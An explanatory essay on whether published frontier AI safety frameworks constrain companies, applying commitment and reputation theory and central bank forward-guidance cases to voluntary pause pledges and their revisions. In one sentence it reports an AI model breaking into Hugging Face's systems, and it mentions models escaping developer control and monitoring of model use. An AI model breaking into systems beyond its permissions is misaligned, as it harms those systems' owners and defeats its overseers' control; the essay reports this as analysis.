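# Do Published AI Safety Policies Bind Companies and Regulators in Later Disputes?

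## What published AI safety policies are and what it means for one to bind

A frontier safety framework is a document in which an AI company sets out how it will detect and handle catastrophic risks from its most capable models. These risks include help with making biological weapons, large cyberattacks, AI systems that take over AI research, and models that escape their developers' control. Companies began publishing such frameworks voluntarily in 2023, and since January 2026 a California law has required large developers to publish one and follow it.

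A published AI safety policy is a plan for a situation that has not come up yet. When it does, following the plan will usually delay the company or cost it money, and a rival, a customer or a government may be pressing it to do something else. People disagree about whether the policy still constrains anyone at that point, partly because they mean different things by "constrain".

### Origin and spread

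METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, proposed these policies in 2023, when it was called ARC Evals. *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023) describes a policy in which a developer states what level of ability it can handle safely with its present protections, and at what level it would be too dangerous to keep deploying models or building stronger ones until those protections improve. The policy has five parts. The developer names the test results that would show a model is too dangerous, lists the protections it relies on, and commits to tests that would catch the danger early. It also states whether it would pause if its protections fell behind, and arranges for outsiders to check all this and for changes to the policy to be made openly and without haste.

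METR hoped to win over both people who want a moratorium on AI development and people who think worries about its risks are premature, since any pause would depend on what the tests found. It did not expect voluntary commitments to contain the risks by themselves. It also allowed a developer to continue if rivals raced ahead and the developer had tried everything else, including lobbying hard for regulation. But the developer would have to tell its employees, its board and the authorities that it was invoking this exception and that its own work was no longer safe.

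Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, published its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) on 19 September 2023, a week before METR's explanation appeared. It credited ARC Evals with originating the approach. In *Responsible Capability Scaling*, Anthropic described its commitment to pause as perhaps the most notable part of the policy. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, published its Preparedness Framework in December 2023.

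Governments then helped spread the practice. At the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024, Britain and South Korea announced that sixteen companies had agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments; four more joined later. AGORA, an archive of AI policy documents, has a copy of the text, *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). Each company promised to publish a safety framework by the next summit, held in France in February 2025, and to set thresholds above which it would consider a severe risk intolerable. If it could not keep the risk below its thresholds, it promised "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all". The text allows companies to change their approach as the science develops if they publish the change and their reasons.

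METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) lists twelve companies that had published a framework by December 2025: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Magic, Naver, Meta, G42, Cohere, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI and Nvidia. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists six others that had signed the Seoul commitments but not published a framework, including Mistral in France and Zhipu in China. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks, grades nine companies in its *AI Safety Index* (2026). In July 2026 the index still found no published framework at Zhipu (by then called Z.ai), Alibaba Cloud or DeepSeek. Zhipu was therefore more than a year late on the easiest Seoul commitment, which was to publish a framework at all.

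In December 2024, seventeen Chinese companies, including Alibaba and DeepSeek, pledged to assess models before release and to keep testing them afterwards, according to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026). The paper recommends that Chinese regulators make frontier safety frameworks mandatory.

### What a framework contains

Most frameworks center on if-then commitments, promises to take a stated precaution if a model reaches a stated level of dangerous ability, called the capability threshold.

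In an example from METR, a developer commits to test whether a model could walk a would-be terrorist through the laboratory work needed to make a biological weapon. If the tests find that it could, the developer must make sure that no user can get the model to help with such work and that nobody can steal the model's weights, the numbers that allow whoever holds them to run it. The developer does not deploy the model, even to its own staff, unless it can prevent the misuse. If it cannot prevent the theft, it secures the weights as well as it can and develops no further models with that ability until its security is good enough.

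Real frameworks follow this pattern in their own terms. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* has two thresholds, High and Critical. A model that reaches High needs safeguards before OpenAI deploys it, and one that reaches Critical also needs them during development, whether or not OpenAI plans to release it.

METR compared the twelve frameworks as they stood in December 2025 and counted how many contained each of nine elements.

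| Element | Frameworks with it | Companies without it |
|---|---|---|
| Capability thresholds | 9 | Naver, Cohere, Nvidia |
| Security for model weights | 11 | Naver |
| Safeguards on deployed models | 12 | none |
| Conditions for halting deployment | 9 | Magic, Cohere, Nvidia |
| Conditions for halting development | 8 | Naver, Cohere, Amazon, xAI |
| Tests designed to draw out a model's full abilities | 7 | Magic, Naver, Cohere, xAI, Nvidia |
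| Timing and frequency of tests | 9 | Cohere, xAI, Nvidia |
| Oversight inside or outside the company | 12 | none |
| Provision for updating the policy | 12 | none |

All twelve companies provided for changing their policy, and four named no condition under which they would stop developing a model. Policies that are counted together also differ greatly in strength. Meta and xAI both count as having capability thresholds, but Meta committed to stopping development if a model reached its critical threshold and the company could not reduce the risk, while xAI's framework covers thresholds and procedures that the company "may utilize".

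Who makes the decisions under a safety policy matters as much as its thresholds. At OpenAI, an internal Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, the company's leadership can accept or reject them, and a board committee oversees the decision. The people who apply the framework therefore also bear the commercial cost of applying it strictly.

### Documents that are easy to confuse with a framework

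AI companies publish several other kinds of safety document, and arguments about whether a company "broke its safety policy" are often confused because the two sides mean different documents.

A usage policy sets rules for customers, and might forbid them to use a model for weapons development or surveillance. The company's framework restricts the company itself, so a dispute over what an army may do with a model is normally about usage limits and does not involve the framework.

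A system card is the safety report a company issues with a particular model. It describes the tests the company ran, what they found and which safeguards are in place. A risk report is broader, and in it the company argues how much danger its models pose at a given date, taking its safeguards into account. Both consist mainly of statements of fact, which can be false when published, whereas a framework consists mainly of statements about future conduct, and the usual complaint is that the company later didn't do what it said.

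Companies also publish legal compliance documents, which came with the new laws. Anthropic publishes a Frontier Compliance Framework to satisfy the California statute. In announcing it, Anthropic wrote that the RSP would "remain our voluntary safety policy" and might differ from what regulation requires. OpenAI made the same division in May 2026. Its *Frontier Governance Framework* covers its duties under the California law and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, while the Preparedness Framework remains the company's own approach.

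The two OpenAI documents overlap but are not interchangeable. The Frontier Governance Framework, which OpenAI wrote for regulators, takes its scope from the statutes. The severe harms it covers include a single incident that causes more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses. The Preparedness Framework may define catastrophic risk differently. OpenAI's legal department oversees changes to the Frontier Governance Framework, and the company commits to publishing material changes, with its justification, within 30 days. Showing that OpenAI departed from the Preparedness Framework does not by itself show that it departed from the Frontier Governance Framework.

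### Four senses of "bind"

A policy *binds in conduct* if the company acts differently because of it. This sense matters most for safety and is the hardest to establish, because a company may do what its policy requires for other reasons.

OpenAI's handling of its Astra model in the summer of 2026 shows how hard it is to tell whether a safety policy changed a company's decisions. On 7 August OpenAI concluded that Astra, then in development, might have reached the Critical threshold for cyberattack ability. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports that the company then began to monitor every use of the model with tools, and that this monitoring takes roughly a fifth as much computing power as the activity it covers. The same statement announces a two-week pause in some training and a hold on the largest planned training run. OpenAI's *Path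 to Astra* (2026) confirmed on 1 September that the model met the threshold, and two days later the company released it with stronger protections, according to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026). These steps look like the result of an if-then commitment, but OpenAI also attributed the slowdown to a recent incident in which another of its models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Because OpenAI tied the extra monitoring to the threshold, the monitoring is fair evidence that the framework changed something, though the pause might have happened without any framework.

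A policy *binds by cost* if the company can break it but would be harmed by doing so. Employees may resign, customers may trust the company's next promise less, or the company may have to explain itself in public. The greater the harm, the more strongly the policy binds, but a company will still break it when keeping it would do more harm.

A policy *binds in law* if a court or a regulator can enforce it. Its legal force might come from a statute that requires the company to follow the policy, or from older laws against misleading customers or investors.

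Finally, a policy *binds the other side* if it changes what someone other than its author does. A government might accept a limit that a company announced long before the government became its customer, or a regulator might judge a company by the company's own thresholds. METR had something like this in mind when it hoped voluntary policies would give the world practice for later regulation.

Evidence that a policy binds in one of these senses is weak evidence that it binds in another. A voluntary policy that no court would enforce can still change engineers' daily work if staff have built their procedures around it. A company can also comply fully with an enforceable framework without changing what it does, if the framework requires little.

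### Why publish in advance, and why it may not help

The argument for publishing a policy early is that the company can choose a rule before it knows exactly what it will have to give up to follow it. Before a dispute, it does not yet know which model will cross a threshold, how far ahead its rivals will be or which customer will object. Once a dispute has begun, any principle it announces will look like an argument for what it already wants. Publishing early also lets others compare the company's later conduct with what it said it would do. Employees can cite the policy to their managers, and journalists, who would not know about a private plan, can ask why the company departed from it.

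The sceptic answers that a company can always rewrite its own policy, and there is plenty of evidence for this view. METR's *Published company policies* lists nine versions of Anthropic's RSP, five of them since February 2026. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* calls that framework "a living document", and Goldman and Kahn (2025), in *OpenAI updated its safety framework*, reported that OpenAI stopped treating mass manipulation and disinformation as a critical risk in the April 2025 revision. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that OpenAI was rewriting the framework again in August 2026, just as Astra approached the Critical threshold. The Future of Life Institute concluded in July 2026 that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or voided pledges to pause unilaterally. Even Anthropic conceded part of the point when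 it praised the California law for ensuring that companies could not quietly abandon such commitments once models improved or competition grew, which implies that they could without the law.

Revising a policy does not prove bad faith, however. When Anthropic launched the RSP in 2023, it expected that "rapid iteration and course correction will almost certainly be necessary", and an unrevised framework would soon describe models that no longer exist. Some revisions add obligations. Google DeepMind, for example, has extended its framework to cover manipulation and misaligned models. OpenAI presented its August 2026 rewrite as an extension of the existing rules. At the end of September, its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* reported that the company was still working on a framework to codify its new practices. A revision's direction and timing are more telling, especially whether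 the company loosened a commitment just as that commitment was about to become burdensome. Outsiders can check both only because the company published the earlier version.

Several disputes in 2026 tested these views. In February, Anthropic revised its RSP and dropped its commitment to pause unilaterally. OpenAI's public statements about safety became part of the argument in lawsuits against it. Anthropic refused to give the Pentagon unrestricted use of its models, citing autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance, and lost the contract. In June, the US Commerce Department ordered the suspension of Anthropic's Fable 5 on national security grounds, days after the company released it with safeguards.

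## Whether a promise will still be worth keeping

The companies in those disputes wrote their safety policies when following them required little sacrifice. A company can sincerely promise to pause if its models become dangerous and still find, when such a model arrives, that pausing is no longer in its interest. Economists call this time inconsistency, meaning that the best plan to announce today is no longer the best one to follow later. Most of the theory comes from work on governments and central banks, but it can also help readers judge in advance whether a company is likely to keep a promise.

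### Time inconsistency

Kydland and Prescott (1977), in *Rules Rather than Discretion*, illustrate the problem with a flood plain. A government would prefer that nobody build houses there, so it announces that it will not build dams to protect them. But once houses stand there, its best course is to protect them with dams and levees, despite the expense. People can predict this, so they build houses, and the government then builds the dams. The announcement fails even though nobody acts foolishly or learns anything new. A law against building on the plain would have left everyone better off.

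The general version has two periods. Call the government's policy in the second period p, what people do in the first period x, and the welfare of society S. People choose x partly by guessing p. A government that could fix p at the start would count all of its effects:

effect of p on S = (effect with x held fixed) + (effect of p on x) × (effect of x on S)

A government that waits until the second period ignores the last term, because people have already acted and x can no longer change. Its choice is the best available at that moment but worse than the plan it would have fixed at the start. The choice and the plan are the same only if people's expectations of p do not affect x, or if x does not affect S.

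Patents pose the same problem. Once an invention exists, society gains most by letting everyone copy it, but inventors who expected that would invent less. Few people propose cancelling patents on existing inventions, because people can see that this would discourage future ones.

For an AI company, x stands for decisions that other people make early on. Researchers decide where to work, and lawmakers decide whether to give voluntary measures a chance. A believable promise to pause can influence both decisions. By the time a model crosses the threshold, the researchers and lawmakers have already decided, and the company keeps the benefit of their decisions whether it pauses or not.

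Kydland and Prescott conclude that policymakers should follow rules, but they stress that this is not because policymakers are "stupid or evil". They want the rules to be simple, so that everyone can see a departure, and slow to change except in emergencies. They suggest, for example, that changes to the rules take effect only after two years. With that delay, most of Anthropic's revisions of its RSP would not yet be in force. A company that can rewrite its policy and apply the new version the same day has kept the discretion that causes the problem.

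### What makes a promise more than talk

The most direct remedy is to give up the ability to act differently. In *Bargaining as Binding Oneself*, the economist Thomas Schelling recalls coming up with the idea that in a negotiation "freedom may be freedom to capitulate". The other side will press a negotiator who can give way, but has no reason to press one who has made it impossible for himself to do so. Suppose a customer wants an AI company to drop a safeguard. If the chief executive can drop it with a memo, the customer has good reason to keep pushing, but if a statute requires it, the customer has to lobby the legislature instead.

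A voluntary policy leaves a company able to back out, and at worst it is what economists call cheap talk, a message that requires no sacrifice to send and that nobody can check. In *Strategic Information Transmission*, Crawford and Sobel (1982) found that when the speaker knows more than the listener and has different interests, such a message reveals only which of several broad ranges the truth lies in.

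Suppose a lab knows how dangerous its model is on a scale from 0 to 100, while a regulator considers every value equally likely. The regulator wants restrictions that match the danger, and the lab wants them 10 points looser. If the regulator believed whatever number the lab named, the lab would understate the danger, so the regulator can't trust an exact number. The lab can credibly convey only whether the danger is below or above 70. The regulator then sets restrictions at 35 or 85, the midpoints of the two ranges. A lab whose model is at exactly 70 wants restrictions of 60, equally far from both, and labs on either side of 70 do best by telling the truth. If the lab wanted restrictions 25 or more points looser, it couldn't credibly convey anything about the danger.

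A promise to pause is also a message about how much the company would give up to keep it, which outsiders cannot see. Companies that would pause and companies that would not both want the public to think they would, so the promise alone does not help anyone tell them apart. It becomes informative when a company would lose something by breaking it. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* covers this case, which falls between cheap talk and claims that a listener can verify.

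Publicity may be one thing that makes a promise harder to break. Fearon (1994), in *Domestic Political Audiences and the Escalation of International Disputes*, modeled a crisis between two states in which a leader who backs down suffers "audience costs" at home that grow the longer the public confrontation lasts. These costs discourage bluffing, so each side gradually learns what the other really wants. By the same logic, a company that cites its safety policy in public during a dispute will find it harder to back down than one that makes the same argument in private.

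Researchers dispute how often audience costs matter in practice. Leaders tend to avoid threats they cannot back out of, and voters may care more about the policy itself than about whether it matches what the leader said earlier. But *Audience Costs and the Dynamics of War* fits a model of escalation to monthly records of disputes between states from 1993 to 2007, and estimates that audience costs make it harder for a country to back down in 78 percent of the pairings it covers. That estimate depends on the model's assumptions about how leaders decide. The doubt about voters also applies to AI companies, whose customers may care more about product quality than about whether the company kept its word.

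### When reputation is enough

Someone who makes promises repeatedly also needs people to believe the later ones. Barro and Gordon (1983), in *Rules, Discretion and Reputation in a Model of Monetary Policy*, asked whether this concern could replace a binding rule. Their central bank can lower unemployment for a while by creating more inflation than people expect. People understand this, so if the bank has made no commitment, they expect high inflation, and the bank produces it without lowering unemployment. If the bank promises zero inflation and people believe it, the bank can gain once by breaking the promise, a gain Barro and Gordon call the temptation. People then expect high inflation in the next period, and the bank's resulting loss, discounted because it comes later, is the enforcement. The bank keeps its promise only if the enforcement is at least as large as the temptation.

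In their example the promise of zero inflation fails. The temptation and the later punishment are the same size, but the punishment comes later and so counts for less. A weaker promise can hold, however, because breaking it brings a smaller gain. The lowest inflation rate that the bank can credibly promise is

(inflation without any promise) × (1 − d)/(1 + d)

where d is the weight the bank puts on the next period. If inflation without a promise would be 10 percent and d is 0.9, the bank can credibly promise about 0.5 percent. If d is 0.5, it can manage only 3.3 percent. An AI company that promises less than the ideal may for the same reason be the one more likely to do what it promised.

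The comparison for a lab that has promised to pause is similar. Let G be what the lab gains, once, by carrying on with its work instead. Let L be what it loses every year afterwards because it broke its word, for instance in recruits who go elsewhere and officials who no longer give it the benefit of the doubt. With d = 0.9, a loss of 10 next year counts as a loss of 9 today, and each further year counts for less again. If the losses start after a year and never stop, they add up to

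L × d + L × d² + L × d³ + … = L × d/(1 − d)

so the lab does better to keep its promise only if

**G ≤ L × d/(1 − d)**

The table works this out with invented numbers, in any unit of money. L is 15 throughout.

| Situation | d | Gain from breaking the promise | Expected loss | Promise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patient lab, certain detection | 0.9 | 100 | 135 | holds |
| Less patient lab, certain detection | 0.8 | 100 | 60 | fails |
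| Patient lab, 50% chance of detection | 0.9 | 100 | 67.5 | fails |
| Patient lab, public forgets after five years | 0.9 | 100 | 55 | fails |
| Patient lab, close rival | 0.9 | 150 | 135 | fails |

Even in the first row, the promise stops being worth keeping if d falls below about 0.87 or the chance of detection falls below 74 percent. People would also have to hold a breach against the lab for 13 years before its losses outweighed its gain. Barro and Gordon could not settle how long such a punishment would last, because their model allows many answers, each of which supports a different set of promises.

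A lab has more to gain from breaking a promise to pause when a rival is close behind. A six-month pause delays some revenue but leaves the lab ahead if its nearest competitor is two years behind. If the competitor is only six weeks behind, customers may leave during the pause and not come back. Competition can also reduce what the lab loses by breaking its promise, because disappointed employees and customers have nowhere better to go when several companies have dropped similar pledges.

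The weight on next year, d, depends on impatience and, as Barro and Gordon point out, on the chance that the relationship will end, which lowers d. Suppose the lab would have d = 0.9 if it were sure to be in business next year, but sees one chance in nine each year that its reputation will stop mattering, because it might go bankrupt or the government might take over the field. Its d is then 0.9 × 8/9 = 0.8, and the promise fails. A chance of 4 percent a year is already enough to make it fail. If everyone knows the date on which the relationship ends, the promise fails from the start in their model. Nobody can punish a breach in the last period, so the lab will break its word then. That leaves no reputation to protect in the period before, so the lab will break its word in that period too, and so on back to the start.

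This is a particular problem for AI safety policies. If a lab's leaders expect AI to transform the economy within a few years, and think the first lab to get there will have little further need of anyone's trust, the lab has a low d just when its framework is supposed to apply. A model that can cross a dangerous capability threshold is also likely to be worth a lot of money, so G is high at the same time.

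*An Investigation of the Gains from Commitment in Monetary Policy* (Schaumburg and Tambalotti, 2003) treats commitment as a matter of degree. Its model central bank makes the best plan it can, then abandons it with a fixed probability. Full commitment and full discretion are the two extremes. Safety policies are also better understood this way than as either binding or not. But a fixed probability doesn't suit labs well, because a lab is most likely to abandon its policy when its model is most valuable. A record of keeping promises when that required little sacrifice is weak evidence of what the lab will do then.

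### Promises with a way out

A safety promise can turn out to be a mistake. A lab may have promised to pause when a model reaches a test score that proves unrelated to danger, or a pause may give the lead to a developer with no safeguards. A company that could never depart from its policy would have to follow it even in those cases.

Amador, Werning and Angeletos (2006) study this in *Commitment vs. Flexibility* using the example of a person saving for retirement. She knows that she will be tempted to spend too much, but also that she may have a real need for the money that only she can observe. If someone else could verify the need, she could sign a contract that released the money only when the need was real, and commitment would no longer conflict with flexibility. Since nobody else can, any freedom she leaves herself to spend in an emergency also lets her spend when she is only tempted.

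Their solution sets a floor on how much she must save and leaves her free to choose above it. Under fairly general conditions, no more complicated rule does better, because temptation inflates her apparent needs. Suppose that the worst real emergency would double the value of spending now, and that temptation exaggerates every need by a quarter. If she behaves as if her need were more than double the normal level, no real emergency could explain it, so letting her choose in that range has no benefit. The best floor starts to bind a little before that point. A safety policy built this way would set a few minimum precautions, such as security for model weights, that the company could not waive for any reason, and would leave the rest to its judgment.

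Ambrus and Egorov (2013), in *Comment on "Commitment vs. Flexibility"*, corrected part of this analysis. They showed that the best arrangement can include "money-burning", a penalty that benefits nobody and serves only to discourage false excuses. An escape clause works in a similar way if using it carries a penalty. In the central bank version, a government appoints a banker who dislikes inflation more than it does, and can dismiss the banker only at a loss to itself. The government would accept that loss only in an extreme crisis, so the banker holds firm in ordinary times and gives way in an extreme crisis to avoid dismissal.

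Suppose the patient lab from the table has an escape clause, and would lose 60 by invoking it, perhaps because it must publish an admission that its safeguards are inadequate and submit to an outside investigation. If the lab would lose 20 by pausing, it pauses. If it would lose 200, it invokes the clause and loses 60 instead. Without the clause, it would have broken the promise outright, since 200 is more than the 135 it would lose by doing so, and its later promises would have been worth little. With the clause, it openly declines to pause, and its reputation can survive if people accept the clause as part of the original promise.

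The clause also weakens the promise. If pausing would cost 100, the lab would have paused under the plain promise, because 100 is less than 135. With the clause, it pays 60 and does not pause. The same happens for every cost between 60 and 135, so a cheap escape clause can be worse than no clause.

Another problem with applying this theory to companies rather than central banks is that the government in these models cares about the same things as the public. An AI company compares the price of the clause with its own cost of pausing, while much of the harm from carrying on would fall on other people. If carrying on with a dangerous model would cost the public 500 in expected harm, the lab that pays 60 to avoid a pause costing 200 has made a bad decision for everyone else. Raising the price of the clause alone would not change that, because above 135 the lab would do better to break the promise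 outright. It would pause only if using the clause and breaking the promise outright each cost it more than 200. Under METR's original design, a lab that carried on because rivals had raced ahead had to admit this to its staff, its board and the authorities. How strongly that would deter a lab depends on what those people would do with the information.

A rule can require an audit of an excuse instead of charging for it. In *Commitment vs. Flexibility with Costly Verification* (2016), Halac and Yared consider someone who may act freely up to a limit and must ask for an audit to go beyond it. They find that this limit with an escape clause is the best possible rule if audits are cheap enough. If audits cost more, a better rule may exist, but it would require the auditor to stick to decisions that look wasteful afterwards. If the auditor cannot commit to that, the simple escape clause is best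 whenever auditing is worthwhile at all.

Germany's limit on public borrowing shows how much the wording of an escape clause matters. Until 2010, Halac and Yared report, the government could exceed the limit if there was a "distortion of the macroeconomic equilibrium", which left much open to interpretation. Since then the clause has covered natural disasters and unusual emergencies outside the government's control, and parliament must approve its use along with a plan for repaying the extra debt. An AI company's clause that applied when "the competitive landscape" changed would be similarly vague. An auditor could check whether a rival has released a model with a given score, but would find it much harder to check whether that rival is about to overtake the company.

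### Where AI companies differ from the models

The basic reputation model assumes that everyone can see a breach, but outsiders often cannot tell whether an AI company has broken its policy, because the company runs the tests, interprets the results and decides whether the model has reached the threshold. Loose wording, as in xAI's framework, also makes it hard to say what would count as a breach. Barro and Gordon consider the case where people see only an outcome that depends partly on luck. People then withdraw their trust whenever the outcome is bad enough, so they sometimes punish a policymaker who did nothing wrong. With AI, outcomes are even less reliable evidence of a breach, since a company could skip its safeguards for years before anything went wrong.

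The models also assume a stable audience that remembers the promise and wants it kept. But the people who matter to an AI company change jobs, governments change at elections, and some customers would be glad to see a safeguard removed. An official who wants a model without restrictions may reward the breach, which would make L negative for that part of the audience. Only evidence can show how much companies have actually lost by breaking voluntary promises.

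Finally, the lab in the table is a single decision-maker with a single d. In a real company, the executives who decide whether to pause may leave before most of the losses arrive, so they may give those losses less weight than the company's long-term owners would. Differences within a company can also strengthen a promise. Employees who joined because of a safety policy can resign the week the company breaks it, and that loss is immediate, so it isn't discounted. If the less patient lab in the table would lose at least 40 from immediate resignations, on top of the 60 it stands to lose later, the gain of 100 no longer outweighs the losses and the lab keeps its promise.

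## What central bank forward guidance shows

Central banks have made and revised public promises for much longer than AI companies. Forward guidance is a central bank's public statement about its future interest rates. Central banks relied on it heavily after the 2008 financial crisis and again during the pandemic, and some later had to choose between what they had announced and what the economy seemed to need. Investors trade contracts on future interest rates, so researchers can tell from the prices how much investors believed each announcement.

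### Promising low rates in advance

A central bank usually fights a recession by cutting its interest rate, which makes borrowing cheaper. When the rate is already near zero, the bank has little room to cut it. *The Zero Bound on Interest Rates and Optimal Monetary Policy* (Eggertsson and Woodford, 2003) showed that the bank can still help the economy by promising to keep the rate at zero for longer than it will later want to.

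This works because spending depends on the rates people expect as well as on today's rate. In their model,

output gap today = output gap expected next quarter − σ × (real interest rate − natural rate)

The output gap is the percentage by which output exceeds its normal level. This quarter's gap equals the gap expected next quarter minus σ times the difference between the real interest rate and the natural rate. The real rate is the bank's rate minus expected inflation, the natural rate is the real rate that would keep output normal, and σ measures how strongly spending responds to interest rates. Next quarter's gap depends on the following quarter's gap in the same way, so today's gap depends on the whole expected path of rates. A bank that cannot lower its rate now can therefore still raise output today by lowering the rate people expect three years from now.

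In their example, a shock pushes the natural rate from 4 percent down to −2 percent, and each quarter it has a one in ten chance of recovering. If the bank aims for zero inflation and everyone expects it to raise rates as soon as the natural rate recovers, output falls 14 percent below normal and prices fall by 10 percent a year. The best credible promise would prevent most of this slump by committing the bank to hold its rate at zero for five extra quarters after a shock lasting 15 quarters. The drawback is a boom and slightly higher prices afterwards.

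By then the slump is over and the bank would rather raise rates at once, which is the time inconsistency problem again. Eggertsson and Woodford advise a bank to start following its rule in ordinary times, so that people have seen it follow the rule before they have to rely on it.

### Forecasts that sound like promises

A central bank that announces three years of low rates may be making a forecast or a promise. In *Macroeconomic Effects of Federal Reserve Forward Guidance*, Campbell, Evans and colleagues (2012) call guidance Delphic, after the Greek oracle, if it only forecasts what the economy and the bank will probably do. They call it Odyssean if it commits the bank to a course of action, after Odysseus, who had his crew tie him to the mast. If the economy recovers early, a bank that made a Delphic forecast should raise rates early, while a bank that made an Odyssean promise should still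 keep them low, although only its reputation holds it to that promise.

The same words can serve as a promise or a forecast. In January 2012 the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, said it expected exceptionally low rates until "late 2014". Campbell and colleagues thought outsiders could reasonably read this either way, even though one of them, Charles Evans, attended the meetings where the Fed set its policy.

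The researchers measured how much each of the Fed's earlier statements, from 1990 to 2007, moved the prices of interest rate futures that day. They separated surprises about the current rate from surprises about later rates. When a statement raised the rate that investors expected a year ahead by 1 percentage point, yields on long-term corporate bonds rose by about a third of a point. Surprises about the current rate had no detectable effect on those yields, so investors were clearly responding to what the Fed said about the future.

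When the Fed announced higher future interest rates, professional forecasters tended to expect less unemployment, even though higher rates reduce spending and so should have led them to expect more. Campbell and colleagues infer that forecasters took the announcements partly as news that the Fed knew the economy was stronger than it looked. Their trust in the Fed's forecasts is only weak evidence that they would have trusted a promise the Fed would later want to break.

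Investors sometimes concluded the opposite of what the Fed's words suggested. In March 2009, the Fed announced large bond purchases and changed its forecast of how long rates would stay low from "some time" to "an extended period". Long-term yields fell, as the Fed intended, but investors also came to expect an earlier recovery and therefore earlier rate increases.

Campbell, Fisher and colleagues (2016) found in *Forward Guidance and Macroeconomic Outcomes Since the Financial Crisis* that a simple policy rule would have done better than the Fed's guidance in the first years after the crisis. From late 2011, after the Fed had begun naming dates, its Odyssean guidance appears to have raised economic activity and moved inflation closer to target.

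### Two unemployment thresholds

In December 2012 the Fed replaced the dates in its guidance with economic conditions. Evans had proposed keeping the rate near zero until unemployment fell below 7 percent or expected inflation rose above 3 percent. The Federal Reserve (2012) chose a similar formula, writing that it "currently anticipates" near-zero rates at least as long as unemployment stayed above 6.5 percent, projected inflation was no higher than 2.5 percent, and long-term inflation expectations remained steady. It would also consider other information.

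Bernard Baumohl, an economist quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *Fed to tie interest rate to job gains*, welcomed the switch from dates to an unemployment level because the dates had given employers no reason to hurry. The Fed did not expect to raise rates before unemployment reached 6.5 percent, and it left open how long it would wait afterwards. The New York Times headline *Fed ties rates to joblessness; 6.5% is target* (Appelbaum, 2012) called that level a target, which the Fed had not made it. In March 2014, with unemployment at 6.7 percent, the Fed replaced the number with a general list of things it would consider. It first raised rates in December 2015, when unemployment was 5 percent.

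The Bank of England gave more detail about when its guidance would lapse. The Bank of England's *Monetary policy trade-offs and forward guidance* (2013) set out an intention to keep its rate at 0.5 percent at least until unemployment fell to 7 percent. Three "knockouts" would cancel the guidance:

- The Bank thought inflation would probably be 2.5 percent or more in 18 to 24 months.
- People's expectations of medium-term inflation were no longer firmly anchored.
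- The Bank's financial stability committee judged that low rates threatened the financial system and that regulators could not contain the threat in other ways.

The Bank also called 7 percent a "threshold" rather than a "trigger", meaning that reaching it would lead the Bank to reconsider its rate but not necessarily to raise it.

Specialists kept track of these conditions, but headlines were simpler. The OBR's *Forward guidance by the Monetary Policy Committee* (2013), from Britain's fiscal watchdog, lists all three knockouts. Hern's *Bank of England* (2013), in the New Statesman, ran under a headline about rates staying low until unemployment dropped. City A.M.'s *Bank of England rates unlikely to increase until second half of 2016* included the knockouts, but its headline gave a date without them. Unemployment was then 7.8 percent, and the newspaper said reaching 7 percent would take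 about 750,000 new jobs.

Unemployment fell to 6.9 percent in the three months to February 2014, more than two years before that date. The Bank had chosen unemployment as a measure of spare capacity, while warning that it was unusually unsure how much the economy could produce. Productivity stayed weak, so employers needed more workers to produce a given amount, and unemployment fell while the economy still had room to grow. In February 2014 the Bank replaced the single number with a broader judgment about spare capacity, according to Economics Online's *Forward guidance*. It did not raise its interest rate until November 2017.

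Neither bank broke its promise. Both kept rates low long after unemployment had fallen below the threshold, but inflation gave them little reason to raise rates. These cases therefore can't show whether either bank would have honored a promise that was painful to keep. The main damage was to the credibility of the threshold, since people who had expected borrowing costs to rise when unemployment reached 7 percent learned that the figure did little to determine when rates would rise.

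### Australia's promise that was not meant as one

The Reserve Bank of Australia faced a harder test, because inflation returned while its guidance still pointed to years of low rates. Its *Review of the RBA’s Approach to Forward Guidance* and *Review of the Yield Target* later examined what had gone wrong and traced how the guidance changed.

| Date | What the bank said about its interest rate | Its target for a three-year bond yield |
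|---|---|---|
| March 2020 | No rise until employment improves and the bank is confident inflation will stay between 2 and 3 percent | 0.25 percent |
| November 2020 | No rise expected for at least three years | 0.10 percent |
| February 2021 | Conditions for a rise not expected until 2024 at the earliest | 0.10 percent |
| July 2021 | Conditions not met before 2024 in the bank's "central scenario" | 0.10 percent, but only for a bond maturing in April 2024 |
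| November 2021 | No rise until 2024 still possible, but so is an earlier one | None |
| May 2022 | A rise of 0.25 percentage points | None |

The bank backed its guidance with money, buying three-year government bonds when necessary to keep their yield, the return to an investor, close to the yield target. Such a low yield made sense only if the bank's own rate stayed low for about three years, so the target reinforced the date.

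The bank always attached economic conditions to its guidance, but it found that people remembered only "2024", and many took the date as a promise. The bank had considered explaining the uncertainty more fully, but worried that this would "muddy" the message and make the policy less effective. Keeping its caveats in the background gave the bank some of the benefits of a promise, but it later lost trust as if it had made one. More detailed conditions did not help much either. When the governor said that wages would probably have to grow by more than 3 percent a year, some commentators concluded that the bank had a wages target.

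Investors became doubtful before the public did. By March 2021 other three-year market rates had risen above the bank's target, and the bank was buying bonds and charging more to lend them to traders who wanted to bet against the target. On 27 October, new figures showed unexpectedly high inflation. Over the next two days the bank bought no bonds, and the yield on the target bond rose from 0.24 to 0.77 percent. The governor later said he had not wanted to defend "a target that was losing credibility" before the board could meet. The board dropped the target on 2 November.

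The Reserve Bank of Australia had bought about A$36 billion of bonds to defend the target, and it expected to lose A$1 billion to A$2 billion on them as interest rates rose. That potential loss gave the bank a reason to keep rates low, but not a strong enough one. The bank had said that it would end the target before raising its own rate, but it had never said that it might end the target before the bond matured. It acknowledged that people might give less weight to any similar commitment in future.

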